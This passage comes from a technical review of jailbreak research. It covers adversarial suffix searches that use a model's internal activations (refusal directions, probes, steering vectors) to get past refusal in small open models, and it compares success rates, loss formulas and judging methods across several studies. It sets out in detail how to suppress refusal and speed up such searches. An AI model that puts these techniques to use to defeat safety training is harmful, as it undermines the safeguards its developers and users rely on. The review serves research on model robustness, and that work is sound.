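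| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

The probe version has the most consistent results. Its lead over nanoGCG is small on Qwen and very large on the two Llama models.

The attention results count multiple attempts, so the success rate for one attempt is lower. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well as targeting the selected ones, and Winninger and colleagues advise readers to disregard that result. In the blog post *Subspace Rerouting*, Winninger adds that on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma the method worked only with the selected heads. The attention version is therefore a weak attack, but it provides some evidence that the selected heads take part in refusal.

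The nanoGCG column has problems too. The 53% for Gemma matches the share of requests on which nanoGCG succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 20%, and using that figure would widen the probe version's lead. The 0% for Llama 3.2 3B comes from only 24 attempts, and a method with a true success rate of 12% would fail all 24 about one time in twenty.

The probe version was also much faster. It took about 20 seconds to produce a successful suffix for Llama 3.2 1B and four minutes for Gemma. A single nanoGCG attempt took 94 minutes on Llama and 54 minutes on Gemma, and most attempts failed. (One table in the paper lists 5,610 minutes for nanoGCG on Llama 3.2 1B, but the unit is almost certainly seconds, which would be about 94 minutes.) Training the probes took about 15 minutes, and the searcher can reuse them for every request to the same model.

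The probe did much better than the refusal direction, which is odd because the probe's weights pointed in nearly the same direction. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the direction version. The formula suggests a possible reason. The probe's loss keeps falling as an activation moves further into the harmless region, but the squared distance rises again once the activation passes the target. In the lemon cake example, an edit that scored −12 would have the same loss as edit A, which still leads to a refusal. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

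A low loss doesn't guarantee success either. In one short run on Llama 3.2 1B, the search saved 160 candidate suffixes. The judge counted 92 as successful, but not the one with the lowest loss.

### Why one early target was not enough

Winninger and colleagues also varied the number of target layers. They ran the probe version on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with a suffix of only three tokens.

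When the attack targeted one layer, about a third of the way through the model, every attempt failed. The suffix made the probe at that layer classify the prompt as harmless, as intended, but the probes at later layers soon classified it as harmful again, and the model refused.

With a second target near the end of the model, 54% of attempts succeeded. In these, the probability of "harmless" stayed around 0.6 through the middle layers and rose near the second target, while in the failed attempts it collapsed between the two targets. With a third target in the middle, every attempt succeeded, and the probability stayed close to 1 from the first target onwards.

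Winninger and colleagues conclude that the model can recover from an early push. This may be because a token can influence only the positions after it, so a suffix cannot change any activation at the words of the request. Even if an early push alters the activation at the end of the prompt, attention heads in later layers can still read the evidence of harm from those earlier positions.

The result could also mean that the suffix made the early probe misclassify the prompt without disturbing whatever leads to refusal, which would leave little to recover from. Collu and colleagues warn that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. The paper's measurements across layers fit both explanations. Refusal directions from different layers become nearly identical from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and probes trained on one late layer work well on the others. The early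 directions differ more, so moving an activation along one of them doesn't necessarily move it along the later ones.

The experiment changed both the number of targets and their positions. Winninger and colleagues did not report a run with only the middle or only the late target, so it's unclear whether three targets are necessary or one well-placed target would do. They say they lacked the time to compare enough strategies, and they don't give the number of attempts behind the percentages. The blog post *Subspace Rerouting* also says that a suffix optimised against the same early layer alone did get past refusal. Suffix length may explain the difference, since a three-token suffix gives the search little to vary. Cakar and colleagues' search did better on a phrase check when it suppressed the refusal direction at every layer and position instead of at one, which is further evidence for spreading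 the loss.

Early targets are still useful because the search reaches them fastest, and Winninger and colleagues suggest using them as stepping stones to later ones. But stopping the forward pass at a late target skips little of the computation. The quickest attacks on Llama 3.2 1B ran only a third of the model, while the setup that never failed in this experiment ran nearly all of it.

### Changing the input or changing the activations

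Direct steering edits activations while the model runs, whereas a suffix changes them only through the input. To compare the two, Winninger and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on 60 harmful sentences in four ways: unchanged, with random tokens added, with successful SSR suffixes, and with direct steering. They steered the same four layers that the suffixes targeted. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations and that layer's refusal direction.

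Both SSR and steering made the cosine negative at the targeted layers. After each steering edit, the cosine rose back towards refusal until the next edit, but with the SSR suffixes it stayed low, even at layers the search had not targeted.

They also compared the activations as a whole using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In the later layers, the activations from SSR and from random suffixes stayed about equally close to those of the unchanged prompts, while the steered activations remained clearly separate.

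The comparison favours SSR in two ways. It includes only suffixes that had already worked, which probably excluded any whose effect faded before the last layers. It also uses a steering coefficient of −3 for SSR and −2 for direct steering, which Winninger calls "slight cheating" in *Subspace Rerouting*. For a request that scored 5, the target would be −10 for the suffix and −5 for the direct edit. The stronger target may explain some of the difference in persistence.

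The finding about normal activations is better supported, though less surprising. With any suffix, the model still processes ordinary tokens as usual, and even random tokens kept the activations close to normal. KL divergence also measures the whole activation, while refusal depends on a small part of it, so an activation can look typical overall even if its component along the refusal direction has changed sign.

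Winninger and colleagues suggest that steering produces activations that no prompt could produce, and that later layers partly undo the change. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of the first claim. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, so prompts can reach only a finite set of points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off one of these points, and a prompt could produce the result only if it landed exactly on another.

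The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's natural activation as a function of the model's weights:

$$g(\Theta) = \big\lVert h_{\text{prompt}}(\Theta) - \big(h_{\text{steered}}(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $h_{\text{steered}}$ is the activation just before the latest edit, and $v$ is the steering vector, which also depends on the weights when it is computed from the model's own activations. Under the proof's assumptions, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. An exact match therefore has probability zero for randomly initialised weights, and this still holds after ordinary training.

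The theorem rules out an exact match but not a close one. SSR's success doesn't contradict it, because SSR needs only enough similarity to change the reply. Mishra and colleagues also caution that success with steering is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. SSR provides separate evidence that a prompt can, but only for refusal and in a few small models. Winninger and colleagues propose using SSR to test other steering vectors. If the loss stops falling well short of the target, the model may not produce the steered behaviour naturally.

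### Suffixes that people can partly read

Like GCG, SSR has no term in its loss to make suffixes fluent, but about 30% of the five-token suffixes from its direction version on Llama 3.2 1B were nearly coherent phrases. These included instructions to answer as a fictional character, phrases that set the request inside a simulation, rules about punctuation, and added words such as "responsibly".

The model often followed these phrases, for example by answering as the character. In *Subspace Rerouting*, Winninger reports that deleting one polite adverb from a suffix made the attack fail, so at least some of the readable words had an effect. These suffixes resemble the role-play and reframing in adversarial prompts that people write by hand, although the search had no examples of such prompts.

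The researchers estimated the share roughly, without measuring perplexity or asking independent readers. Readability also fell quickly with length, and Winninger found a six-token suffix for Gemma already hard to interpret. A phrase that reads well on its own may still look out of place after a request, so the result doesn't show that the prompts would pass a filter for garbled text.

The same search can also find words that increase alignment with the refusal direction. Winninger and colleagues did this by leaving a blank at the end of an unfinished question and searching for words to fill it. About one run in three gave clear results, mostly slurs and words for crimes. When they translated the direction into the output words it promotes, they got "cannot" and "I", the usual start of this model's refusals. In this model, then, harmful words in the input increase alignment with the direction,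 and the direction promotes words of refusal in the output, which is relevant to the doubt about whether it represents harm or refusal. They also tried the method on a sparse autoencoder feature.

### The training data, the baseline and the judge

The training data biased the probes. The 60 harmful instructions came from AdvBench, and 46% of AdvBench is about cybersecurity, so many suffixes turned requests about explosives into programming exercises, in which the model wrote a Python class with an alarming name. With longer suffixes, Llama answered nearly all such requests with cake recipes that described an "explosion" of flavours, which is the lemon tea problem from the toy example.

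This drift makes SSR depend on its judge more than GCG does, because SSR has no target string to keep the reply on topic. Winninger and colleagues first removed explicit refusals with a phrase check, then had a language model score the remaining replies, and read ambiguous cases themselves. They rejected a dedicated safety classifier because it had marked a joke script as harmful and missed a reply they considered a success.

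Judges differ most on borderline replies. Wan and colleagues compared eight evaluators on 1,040 replies. All eight agreed on 928, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had labelled as successes. Winninger admits in *Subspace Rerouting* that Gemma often turned the conversation towards something harmless, so the 84% success rate on Gemma may be especially sensitive to the choice of judge. Akar could not reproduce the paper's reported success rates, and got substantially lower ones after re-judging its outputs with a different classifier.

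All four models were small even for early 2025. Winninger tested models of up to three billion parameters because of the limits of a personal computer, and warns that the method may not work on larger ones. The study also had no black-box baseline, although PAIR and TAP were already available and a capable attacker model might have broken these targets in a few queries.

Even the difference in success rates between SSR and nanoGCG doesn't isolate the benefit of using activations. Both methods use a GCG-style search, but they differ in more than their loss. SSR had its own way of storing and restarting from promising candidates, and its targets and loss weights needed tuning for each model. nanoGCG included a different set of improvements and ran with different suffix lengths.

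## Two experiments that change only the search target

Two small studies from 2026 come closer to isolating what the internal signal adds, because both keep GCG's search but replace its loss, which is based on the probability of a chosen reply, with one based on activations. Cakar and colleagues, at Harvard, worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Akar, in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, used four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. For refusal, the activation-based losses did better, but mostly on the phrase check.

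### Five losses from the refusal direction

Write $s_p^{(l)}$ for the projection of the activation at layer $l$ and position $p$ onto the refusal direction, which is the score from the lemon cake example. Let $l^*$ and $p^*$ be the layer and position where the direction has the most influence, $L$ the number of layers and $P$ the number of token positions. Cakar and colleagues tried five losses:

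$$\text{Single} = \big(s_{p^*}^{(l^*)}\big)^2, \qquad \text{Negative} = s_{p^*}^{(l^*)}$$

$$\text{Layer} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\big(s_{p}^{(l^*)}\big)^2, \qquad \text{Token} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\big(s_{p^*}^{(l)}\big)^2, \qquad \text{All} = \frac{1}{LP}\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\big(s_{p}^{(l)}\big)^2$$

Single and Negative use one activation. Layer covers every position at one layer, Token covers one position at every layer, and All covers everything.

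Four of the five losses square the projection, so minimizing them pushes it toward zero. The plain request for lemon cake scored 5, which gives a loss of 25 under Single, and edit A scored 2, which gives 4. An edit that scored −3 would give 9, so a search using Single would choose edit A even though −3 is further from refusal. Negative doesn't square the projection, so a search using it would choose the edit that scored −3.

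A target of zero for the cosine with the refusal direction may not be low enough. In Winninger's 2024 course project, the search brought this cosine down to −0.00014 and later to −0.05, and the model still refused. Adding meaningless filler to the request also lowered the cosine a good deal. Winninger suggests that a cosine near zero may mean little because almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with very many dimensions. The project covered one small model and few requests.

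The Layer and All losses also include the words of the request. A suffix cannot change the projections at those words, so these terms add to the loss without helping the search choose which token to swap. Any extra guidance from these two losses has to come from the suffix and the template tokens after it.

### A high phrase-check score with almost no content

Cakar and colleagues optimised a universal suffix for 200 steps with each loss and tested it on harmful requests not used in the search. They also ran GCG with its usual loss for the same number of steps. In addition, they tested ablation, which erases the refusal direction inside the model and needs no suffix.

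| Method | Phrase check | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

On the phrase check, All's success rate is 15 percentage points higher than GCG's and close to that of ablation. With the HarmBench classifier, All succeeds on 1% of requests, and no suffix succeeds on more than 4%.

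The first row helps explain the difference. With no attack, 39% of replies passed the phrase check, although neither judge found any harmful ones, so Llama-2 must often refuse in words that aren't on the list. A suffix could therefore raise the phrase-check score just by changing how the model words its refusals.

In the ablation row, where the direction was erased, the HarmBench classifier counted 62% of replies as successes. The model can therefore produce harmful replies, so inability to do so does not explain the suffixes' poor results. The direction is clearly useful for intervening inside the model, but using it to choose text produced very little over this many steps.

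The GCG baseline is also too weak to settle which loss is better. Arditi and colleagues report that GCG scored 34.5% on HarmBench against the same model with a suffix optimised for each request, and 20.0% with one suffix for many requests. Those tests used other requests and a different set-up, but the gap between 20% and 0% suggests that this GCG run had barely started to work. Kehe, Cakar and Guan (2025) acknowledge in *Improving GCG*, an earlier version of the study, that 200 steps were probably too few. So the experiment supports only the claim that, early in a search, some losses based on the refusal direction remove refusal phrases faster than GCG's loss does.

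Kehe and colleagues also measured how closely the suffixes imitated ablation. They computed the distance between the activations of prompts with a suffix and those of the same prompts under ablation, without a suffix. The distance was about 360 for plain prompts and 380 to 430 for prompts with a suffix, so every suffix left the activations further from the ablated state than they were without it. Ablation makes a very small change to one component, while a suffix also changes much else. The measurement needs some caution, because the same table lists cosine similarities slightly above 1, which is impossible, and any added text would move the activations somewhat. Still, the distances fit the results, since the suffixes lowered the refusal score but did not preserve the rest of the activations as ablation does.

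### One position or all of them

The versions of this study differ on which loss works best. In the published version, Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal across all layers and positions beats targeting one, and infer that the model's safety representations are spread through the network. An abstract for an ICLR workshop, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reports that targeting one works better and infers that the representations are localised. Targeting one also did better in the earlier course paper, where Single scored 82% on the phrase check, compared with 75% for All and 76% for GCG.

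Details of the set-up may explain the reversal. Kehe and colleagues measured each layer against its own refusal direction. They also trained the GCG baseline on different requests from those used for the new losses, so their comparison with GCG changed more than the loss. Chance could also explain the reversal, because each score describes only the suffix that reached the lowest loss in training.

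The classifier judges give little evidence about which target works better. HarmBench slightly favours Single in both versions, but only by 4% against 1% in the later one. Llama Guard favours Single in the course paper and All in the later version.

Even a stable ranking would not show where a model stores its safety training. Cakar and colleagues note that a broader loss may just give the search a richer gradient. A loss can be easier to optimise for reasons unrelated to how the model represents refusal. SSR's experiments with several target layers are therefore better evidence for spreading the loss than this study is, though they also have gaps.

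### Where the speed-up came from

The study's 33-fold speed-up over GCG comes from its second method, Soft-GCG, which changes the search but keeps GCG's loss. The speed-up is unrelated to activations.

GCG holds one token at each position of the suffix. Soft-GCG holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model a blend. If $\phi_i$ is the list of adjustable numbers at position $i$ and $E$ is the table of token vectors, the model receives

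$$\tilde e_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\phi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right)^{\!\top} E$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise, which helps the search escape from poor solutions. A blend can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position at once, without testing hundreds of candidate swaps. The temperature $\tau$ falls during the run, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. At the end, the search keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

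Soft-GCG is therefore an output-guided search, and someone who has never heard of a refusal direction could run it.

Cakar and colleagues then ran Soft-GCG on Google's Gemma 3 models and scored it with the phrase check alone. The success rate fell from 57.7% on the model with one billion parameters to 33.6% at four billion and zero at 12 billion. On the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, it was 100% because the suffix made the replies incoherent. The 33.6% is hard to interpret without a classifier judge or a no-suffix baseline, since plain requests to Llama-2 scored 39% on the same kind of check. The zero is more informative because a reply that fails the phrase check is usually a real refusal, but it comes from one search with a limited budget.

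### Copying a steering vector with text

The method in Akar's thesis, ActGCG, searches for a suffix that reproduces the activations a steering vector would have caused. This target is more demanding than a low score on one direction.

The target comes first. Akar runs the plain prompt through the model and adds the steering vector at four layers, at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. The resulting activations, $t_{l,p}$, are the target. The search then looks for a suffix $s$ that produces the same activations without any steering:

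$$\mathcal L(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{p}\big\lVert h_p^{(l)}(x, s) - t_{l,p}\big\rVert^2$$

The template tokens are a convenient place to compare activations because they are the same for every prompt and come immediately before the reply.

In the lemon cake example, suppose the steering vector subtracts 3 units of the refusal direction, moving the original activation from (3, 4) to a target of (1.2, 1.6). Edit A, at (2, 1), has a loss of 1.0. Edit B, at (4, 3), has a loss of 9.8, higher than the unedited request's 9.0, even though edit B scored slightly lower on the refusal direction. This loss penalises every departure from the target, including changes unrelated to refusal, so in principle it should discourage the drift that turned requests about explosives into cake recipes under SSR.

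Mishra and colleagues' theorem implies that the loss almost surely can't reach zero. This holds even for vectors built to force a match at one token, because the activations then diverge at the next one. ActGCG's success therefore depends on whether an approximate match is good enough, which varies with the behaviour.

### Answering in German

The first behaviour, answering English prompts in German, is harmless and easy to check. Akar counted how often each method produced it on 30 prompts, using a language-detection program and a test for repetitive text. For comparison, ordinary GCG searched for a suffix that would make the model begin with a fixed German sentence announcing an answer in German.

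On Gemma-2-2B, ActGCG succeeded on 86.7% of the prompts and GCG on 36.7%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 96.7% and 83.3%. Both methods used the same search with the same number of steps, so the gap, especially on Gemma-2-2B, is good evidence that the activation target helped. However, the fixed sentence may have been a poor choice, and Akar suggests trying several.

The vector's own effect limits what a suffix that imitates it can achieve. When Akar added the vector directly to Gemma's activations at the positions that define the target, the model answered in German 90% of the time. The suffix came close, with 86.7%. Akar also measured how each suffix changed the activations, averaged those changes over the 30 prompts, and added the average back as a steering vector. At the stronger of two settings, Gemma answered in German 80% of the time, somewhat less often than with the suffix.

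Akar doesn't report how often the plain request "Please answer in German" works on its own, though this is the obvious baseline. The thesis uses the request only as a starting point for the search, in place of meaningless filler. With that start, the final success rate was unchanged on two models and a little lower on the other two. Instruction-tuned models usually follow such requests, so this one might well match or beat the optimised suffix.

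The German result shows that a short string can stand in for this steering vector in its effect on activations, but it isn't evidence that anyone needs activations to make a model produce German. German is also an easy case because no safety training discourages it.

### How much the restriction to real tokens costs

Akar tested how much of the difficulty comes from the vocabulary by replacing the suffix with soft tokens, which are vectors that don't have to correspond to any word. Gradient descent can adjust these vectors freely, but nobody can type them into a chat window. With the weaker of two settings for the German vector, soft tokens raised Gemma's success rate from 53.3% to 96.7% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 80.0% to 93.3%. At that setting, the restriction to real tokens caused a large part of the difficulty.

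With the stronger setting, soft tokens did worse than ordinary ones on Qwen, at 70.0% against 96.7%, because many replies were empty. Akar suspects that the vector pushed the activations to values the model couldn't handle. Soft tokens therefore give an upper bound on how closely a suffix can match the target, but not on how often the behaviour appears.

When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real token, the resulting suffix produced no German replies. Similarly, when Mishra and colleagues mapped steered activations to the nearest tokens, the resulting prompts did not produce the steered replies. Soft-GCG deals with this problem by gradually sharpening its token blends, and ActGCG by searching over real tokens from the start.

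On Gemma, prefixes did worse than suffixes, even though a prefix comes before the request and can influence how the model processes every word of it. The best prefix reached 66.7% German. Searching for prefixes that matched steered activations at the request's words as well as the template tokens mostly lowered the rate.

### The same method against refusal

In the refusal experiment, Akar reversed the sign of the refusal direction and optimised a separate suffix for each of 22 harmful requests, one from each category in the test set. Akar used the HarmBench classifier for the main score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were also considered, but their providers' safety filters made it hard to get scores from them.

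| Model and method | Phrase check | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GCG | 36.4% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ActGCG | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GCG | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ActGCG | 90.9% | 40.9% |

By the classifier's count, ActGCG succeeded on six requests on Gemma and GCG on three, while on Qwen ActGCG succeeded on nine and GCG on eleven. In total, ActGCG succeeded in 15 of 44 attempts and GCG in 14 of 44. These differences are tiny, and the refusal runs used one seed. In a German test on Gemma, changing only the numerical precision raised the success rate from 53.3% to 70.0%, a gap that Akar considered within the variation between random seeds.

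Doubling the number of steps raised ActGCG's rate from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen. The thesis does not report longer runs for GCG, so the ranking might change in either direction with more steps.

Adding the vector directly to Gemma's activations gave 50.0% on the HarmBench classifier and 81.8% on the phrase check, a much lower ceiling than for German. Even a suffix that copied the vector perfectly would fail on half of the requests according to the classifier, so some of the shortfall comes from the vector rather than the search.

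The suffixes passed the phrase check more often than the vector did (90.9% against 81.8%) but obtained the requested content about half as often (27.3% against 50.0%). If they were simply weaker copies of the vector, both figures should have been lower. The suffixes reproduced the vector's effect of removing refusal phrases, but not its full effect on content. Akar also found that the loss fell similarly for refusal and German, although the success rates were far apart, and suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding stock phrases than with producing harmful answers.

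### One suffix for many prompts and other models

Akar next optimised universal suffixes on 20 prompts for German and 22 for refusal. The table gives their success on new prompts for the same model and on the training prompts for related models. The HarmBench classifier scored the refusal results.

| Suffix optimised on | Tested on | German | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Same model, new prompts | 73.3% | 31.8% |
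| | Gemma-1.1-2B | 65.0% | 9.1% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same model, new prompts | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.0% | 31.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Same model, new prompts | 96.7% | 36.4% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 95.0% | 4.5% |

The refusal suffixes worked reasonably well on new requests to the same model. In a second test, Akar trained them on only four categories of harm, and they still worked on 30% to 50% of requests from other categories.

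In the refusal experiment, suffixes transferred poorly to other models. Most rates were no higher than the 4.5% to 13.6% that the thesis's four main models produced with no suffix. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is easy to break. Even targeting randomly chosen attention heads worked on it in SSR's tests. German suffixes transferred well to models of similar or smaller size, less well to Qwen3-4B, and hardly at all to Gemma-2-9B.

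Akar then tried to make the suffixes readable. Halfway through the search, a larger model rewrote the current suffix as fluent text of the same length, and the search continued from the rewritten suffix. For German, with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, Gemma's success rate on new prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and transfer to Gemma-2-9B rose from 5% to 100%, though on a different set of prompts.

The rewriting did not improve the match to the steering vector. The loss jumped when the rewritten text was introduced and finished at about the same level as in a run without rewriting. A simpler explanation for the gain in transfer is that fluent text that makes a model answer in German is likely to contain a request for German, which other models also understand. If so, the gain came from the meaning of the words, and matching the activations contributed little.

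It is also unclear how readable the final suffixes were, because the search goes back to swapping single tokens after the rewrite, with no penalty for nonsense, and the thesis doesn't measure perplexity. Rewriting only at the end guarantees fluent text but was less reliable. GPT-5.5's rewrites produced German 70.0% of the time on Gemma and 93.3% on Llama-3.2-3B, while a rewrite by Llama-3.1-8B reduced Gemma's rate to zero.

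For refusal, rewriting generally made the results worse. In the four-category test on Gemma, GPT-5.5's rewrite cut the HarmBench rate on new requests from the same categories from 30% to 15%, even though 90% of the replies passed the phrase check. Akar suggests that answering in German is easier to put into coherent words than the more complex idea behind the refusal vector.

### Subspace Rerouting under a different judge

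Akar also ran the refusal-direction version of SSR on Gemma-2-2B, with the same 22 requests. One run used the activation at the last token only, as in the original method, and the other used the activations at all the template tokens, as ActGCG does. Both passed the phrase check on every request. On the HarmBench classifier, the last-token run succeeded on one request (4.5%) and the all-token run on five (22.7%). Winninger and colleagues had reported 54% for this version on the same model.

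Differences in judging probably explain part of the gap. Akar re-judged the same suffixes and replies from the original paper and got lower success rates, so only the standard for success had changed. Winninger and colleagues used a language model to grade replies on a scale, and counted some middling grades as successes. In the run that produced 92 successful suffixes for one request, only ten earned the top grade.

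The new runs also differ from the original in their requests, which cover 22 kinds of harm evenly, whereas AdvBench leans heavily towards hacking. Akar changed only the loss and the reading position from ActGCG and did not adopt SSR's full search procedure, which makes the comparison of losses fairer but the test of SSR less faithful. Suffix length may matter too. The thesis used 20-token suffixes, and Winninger and colleagues warn that a suffix nearly as long as the request can change what the request means.

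The thesis also did not test the probe version of SSR, which was its strongest, with a reported 84% success rate on Gemma. That figure comes from the same lenient kind of judging, so it may well be too high, by an unknown amount. SSR's speed advantage is also less certain, because the published times are per successful suffix and so depend on what counts as a success.

### Why suppressing refusal is not enough

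A loss based on refusal doesn't constrain what the model says when it doesn't refuse. The usual refusal direction is the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the easiest way to move against it by changing the prompt's wording may be to change the subject, as in the lemon tea example. A phrase check counts the off-topic reply as a success, but a classifier judge does not.

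GCG's target string partly guards against this, but it controls only the opening of the reply. Winninger and colleagues show a reply from Gemma that begins with exactly GCG's target sentence and declines in the next one. Tan and colleagues likewise found that checking the start of a reply substantially overestimates GCG's success compared with GPT-4o's judgement. When they added simulated annealing, which lets a search accept some worse candidates to explore, early results improved when judged by the start of the reply, but success as judged by GPT-4o remained difficult. The gap between the two measures therefore occurs with target-string losses as well as losses based on activations.

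Two other studies suggest a more specific explanation for the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. A prompt could then suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) observed this in small models by forcing the reply to begin with a few words of agreement, a technique called prefilling. Refusal fell to chance level, but a probe detected harmfulness in the requests just as strongly as before.

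If a model's refusal signal can change independently of its harm signal, a search does not need to hide the harm in a request. Hiding it may be counterproductive, because the harm is part of what the request asks for. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could mix both signals, so a suffix that lowers the activation along it may remove some of the request's meaning along with the refusal. Neither Cakar and colleagues nor Akar separated the two signals, so this remains a conjecture about their results. It would explain why ablation did so much better than the suffixes, since ablation removes the direction from the activations without changing the prompt.

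It also suggests adding the internal signal to GCG's loss instead of replacing the loss with it. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* does this by keeping the chosen reply as a target and adding a term that deactivates the model's safety feature. The target string ties the reply to the request, while the extra term works against refusal. Neither experiment here tried that combination, so they don't show whether the refusal direction would help a search that also scores the content of the reply.

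## A probe as the score in a genetic search

AutoDAN's genetic search produces more readable prompts than SSR or ActGCG, but it has to run the whole model to score each candidate. Mechanistic AutoDAN, introduced by Collu and colleagues in May 2026, keeps the genetic search but scores candidates with a probe that reads the model's activations partway through and estimates how likely the model is to refuse.

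On the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, the probe-guided search succeeded nearly as often as AutoDAN, and each step took about a quarter of the time. It also roughly matched AutoDAN on two smaller models, but there it did just as well when it favoured prompts that the probe scored as likely to be refused.

### The score and what it saves

The new score is the probe's logit, its output before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, at one transformer block (another name for a layer):

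$$z = w \cdot h + b = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of refusal according to the probe, and the search selects for candidates with a low $z$. AutoDAN draws parents in proportion to $e^{S}$, where $S$ is the score. With $S = -z$, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, the odds that the model complies. A candidate with $p = 0.5$ has odds of 1 and a candidate with $p = 0.8$ has odds of 0.25, so the first is four times as likely to become a parent.

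As with SSR, the search can stop the forward pass at the block the probe reads and needs no target string. Qwen-3.6-27B, the largest target, has 64 blocks, so a search with a probe at block 10 skips 54 of them for each candidate. The time per step doesn't fall quite in proportion, partly because each step also includes writing the new candidates.

A prompt with a low probe score counts as a success only if GPT-5-mini judges that the target model's reply, of up to 100 tokens, provides harmful information or is heading that way. To check this judge, Collu and colleagues had a person label 100 replies, half of which it had judged successful, without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 98, so at most two of the 50 counted successes were wrong by the annotator's standard. That is better support than most success rates in this literature have. The standard is fairly lenient, though, since a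 reply can pass before it has provided anything complete.

### Matching the style of the training prompts

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning how harmful requests are usually worded. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on last-layer activations and got over 98% accuracy on test prompts from the same datasets. Accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on its own test prompts but detected only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench.

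They then replaced the harmful content of AdvBench requests with harmless content but kept the grammar, so a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. A classifier trained on the original AdvBench requests still flagged about 79% of the edited ones. A statistical model that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, nearly as good as the classifiers.

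Collu and colleagues faced the same risk because their harmful prompts came from AdvBench and four similar collections, while their harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They dropped harmful prompts that a safety-trained model didn't refuse. Then they gave a language model one prompt of each kind and had it write a harmless request in the style of the harmful one and a harmful request in the style of the harmless one.

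Suppose again that lemon cake is forbidden, and the two prompts are "How do I bake a lemon cake?" and "List three uses of vinegar". The new pair might be "How do I clean a kettle?" and "List three steps for baking a lemon cake". Both groups now contain prompts that open with "How do I" and "List three", so these openings don't help the probe tell the groups apart. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar precaution for a safety classifier, which was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that share their surface structure.

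The process continued until there were 10,000 prompts. Collu and colleagues grouped prompts with similar meaning or wording and put each group entirely into the training, validation or test set, so that a probe couldn't score well by having trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

These steps make the accuracy figures more credible, but all the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, and Collu and colleagues call for tests on independently built datasets. In their data, the prompts labelled for refusal are also the harmful ones, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* likewise finds that these are distinct directions.

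### Success on three models

Collu and colleagues tested linear probes and small neural networks (MLP probes) on 100 requests per configuration. In table cells with two figures, the first is for the linear probe.

| Target model | Template alone | AutoDAN | Block 1 | Block 10 or 11 | Deeper block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 100% | 96%, 96% | 96%, 94% | 92%, 95% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4% | 87% | 93%, 96% | 84%, 89% | 87%, 82% |
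| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0% | 89% | 32%, 28% | 82%, 79% | 73%, 82% |

On the two smaller models, every probe came close to AutoDAN or beat it, even at block 1. But on the large Qwen model, probes at block 1 succeeded on only about 30% of requests, while those at block 10 reached 82% and 79%. That difference is unlikely to be chance, though with 100 requests, the gap between 82% and AutoDAN's 89% could easily be.

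The 4-billion-parameter target, Qwen3Guard-Gen, is an odd choice because it is a moderation model. The Qwen Team trained it on more than a million examples to label prompts and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. It normally outputs a label and a category rather than an answer to the user, so results on it are weak evidence about ordinary chat models of that size.

### Time per iteration and time to success

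On Qwen-3.6-27B, one iteration of AutoDAN's search took 17.44 seconds, and one with the linear probe at block 10 took 4.79. In an hour of searching, that is

$$\frac{3600}{17.44} \approx 206 \qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{3600}{4.79} \approx 752$$

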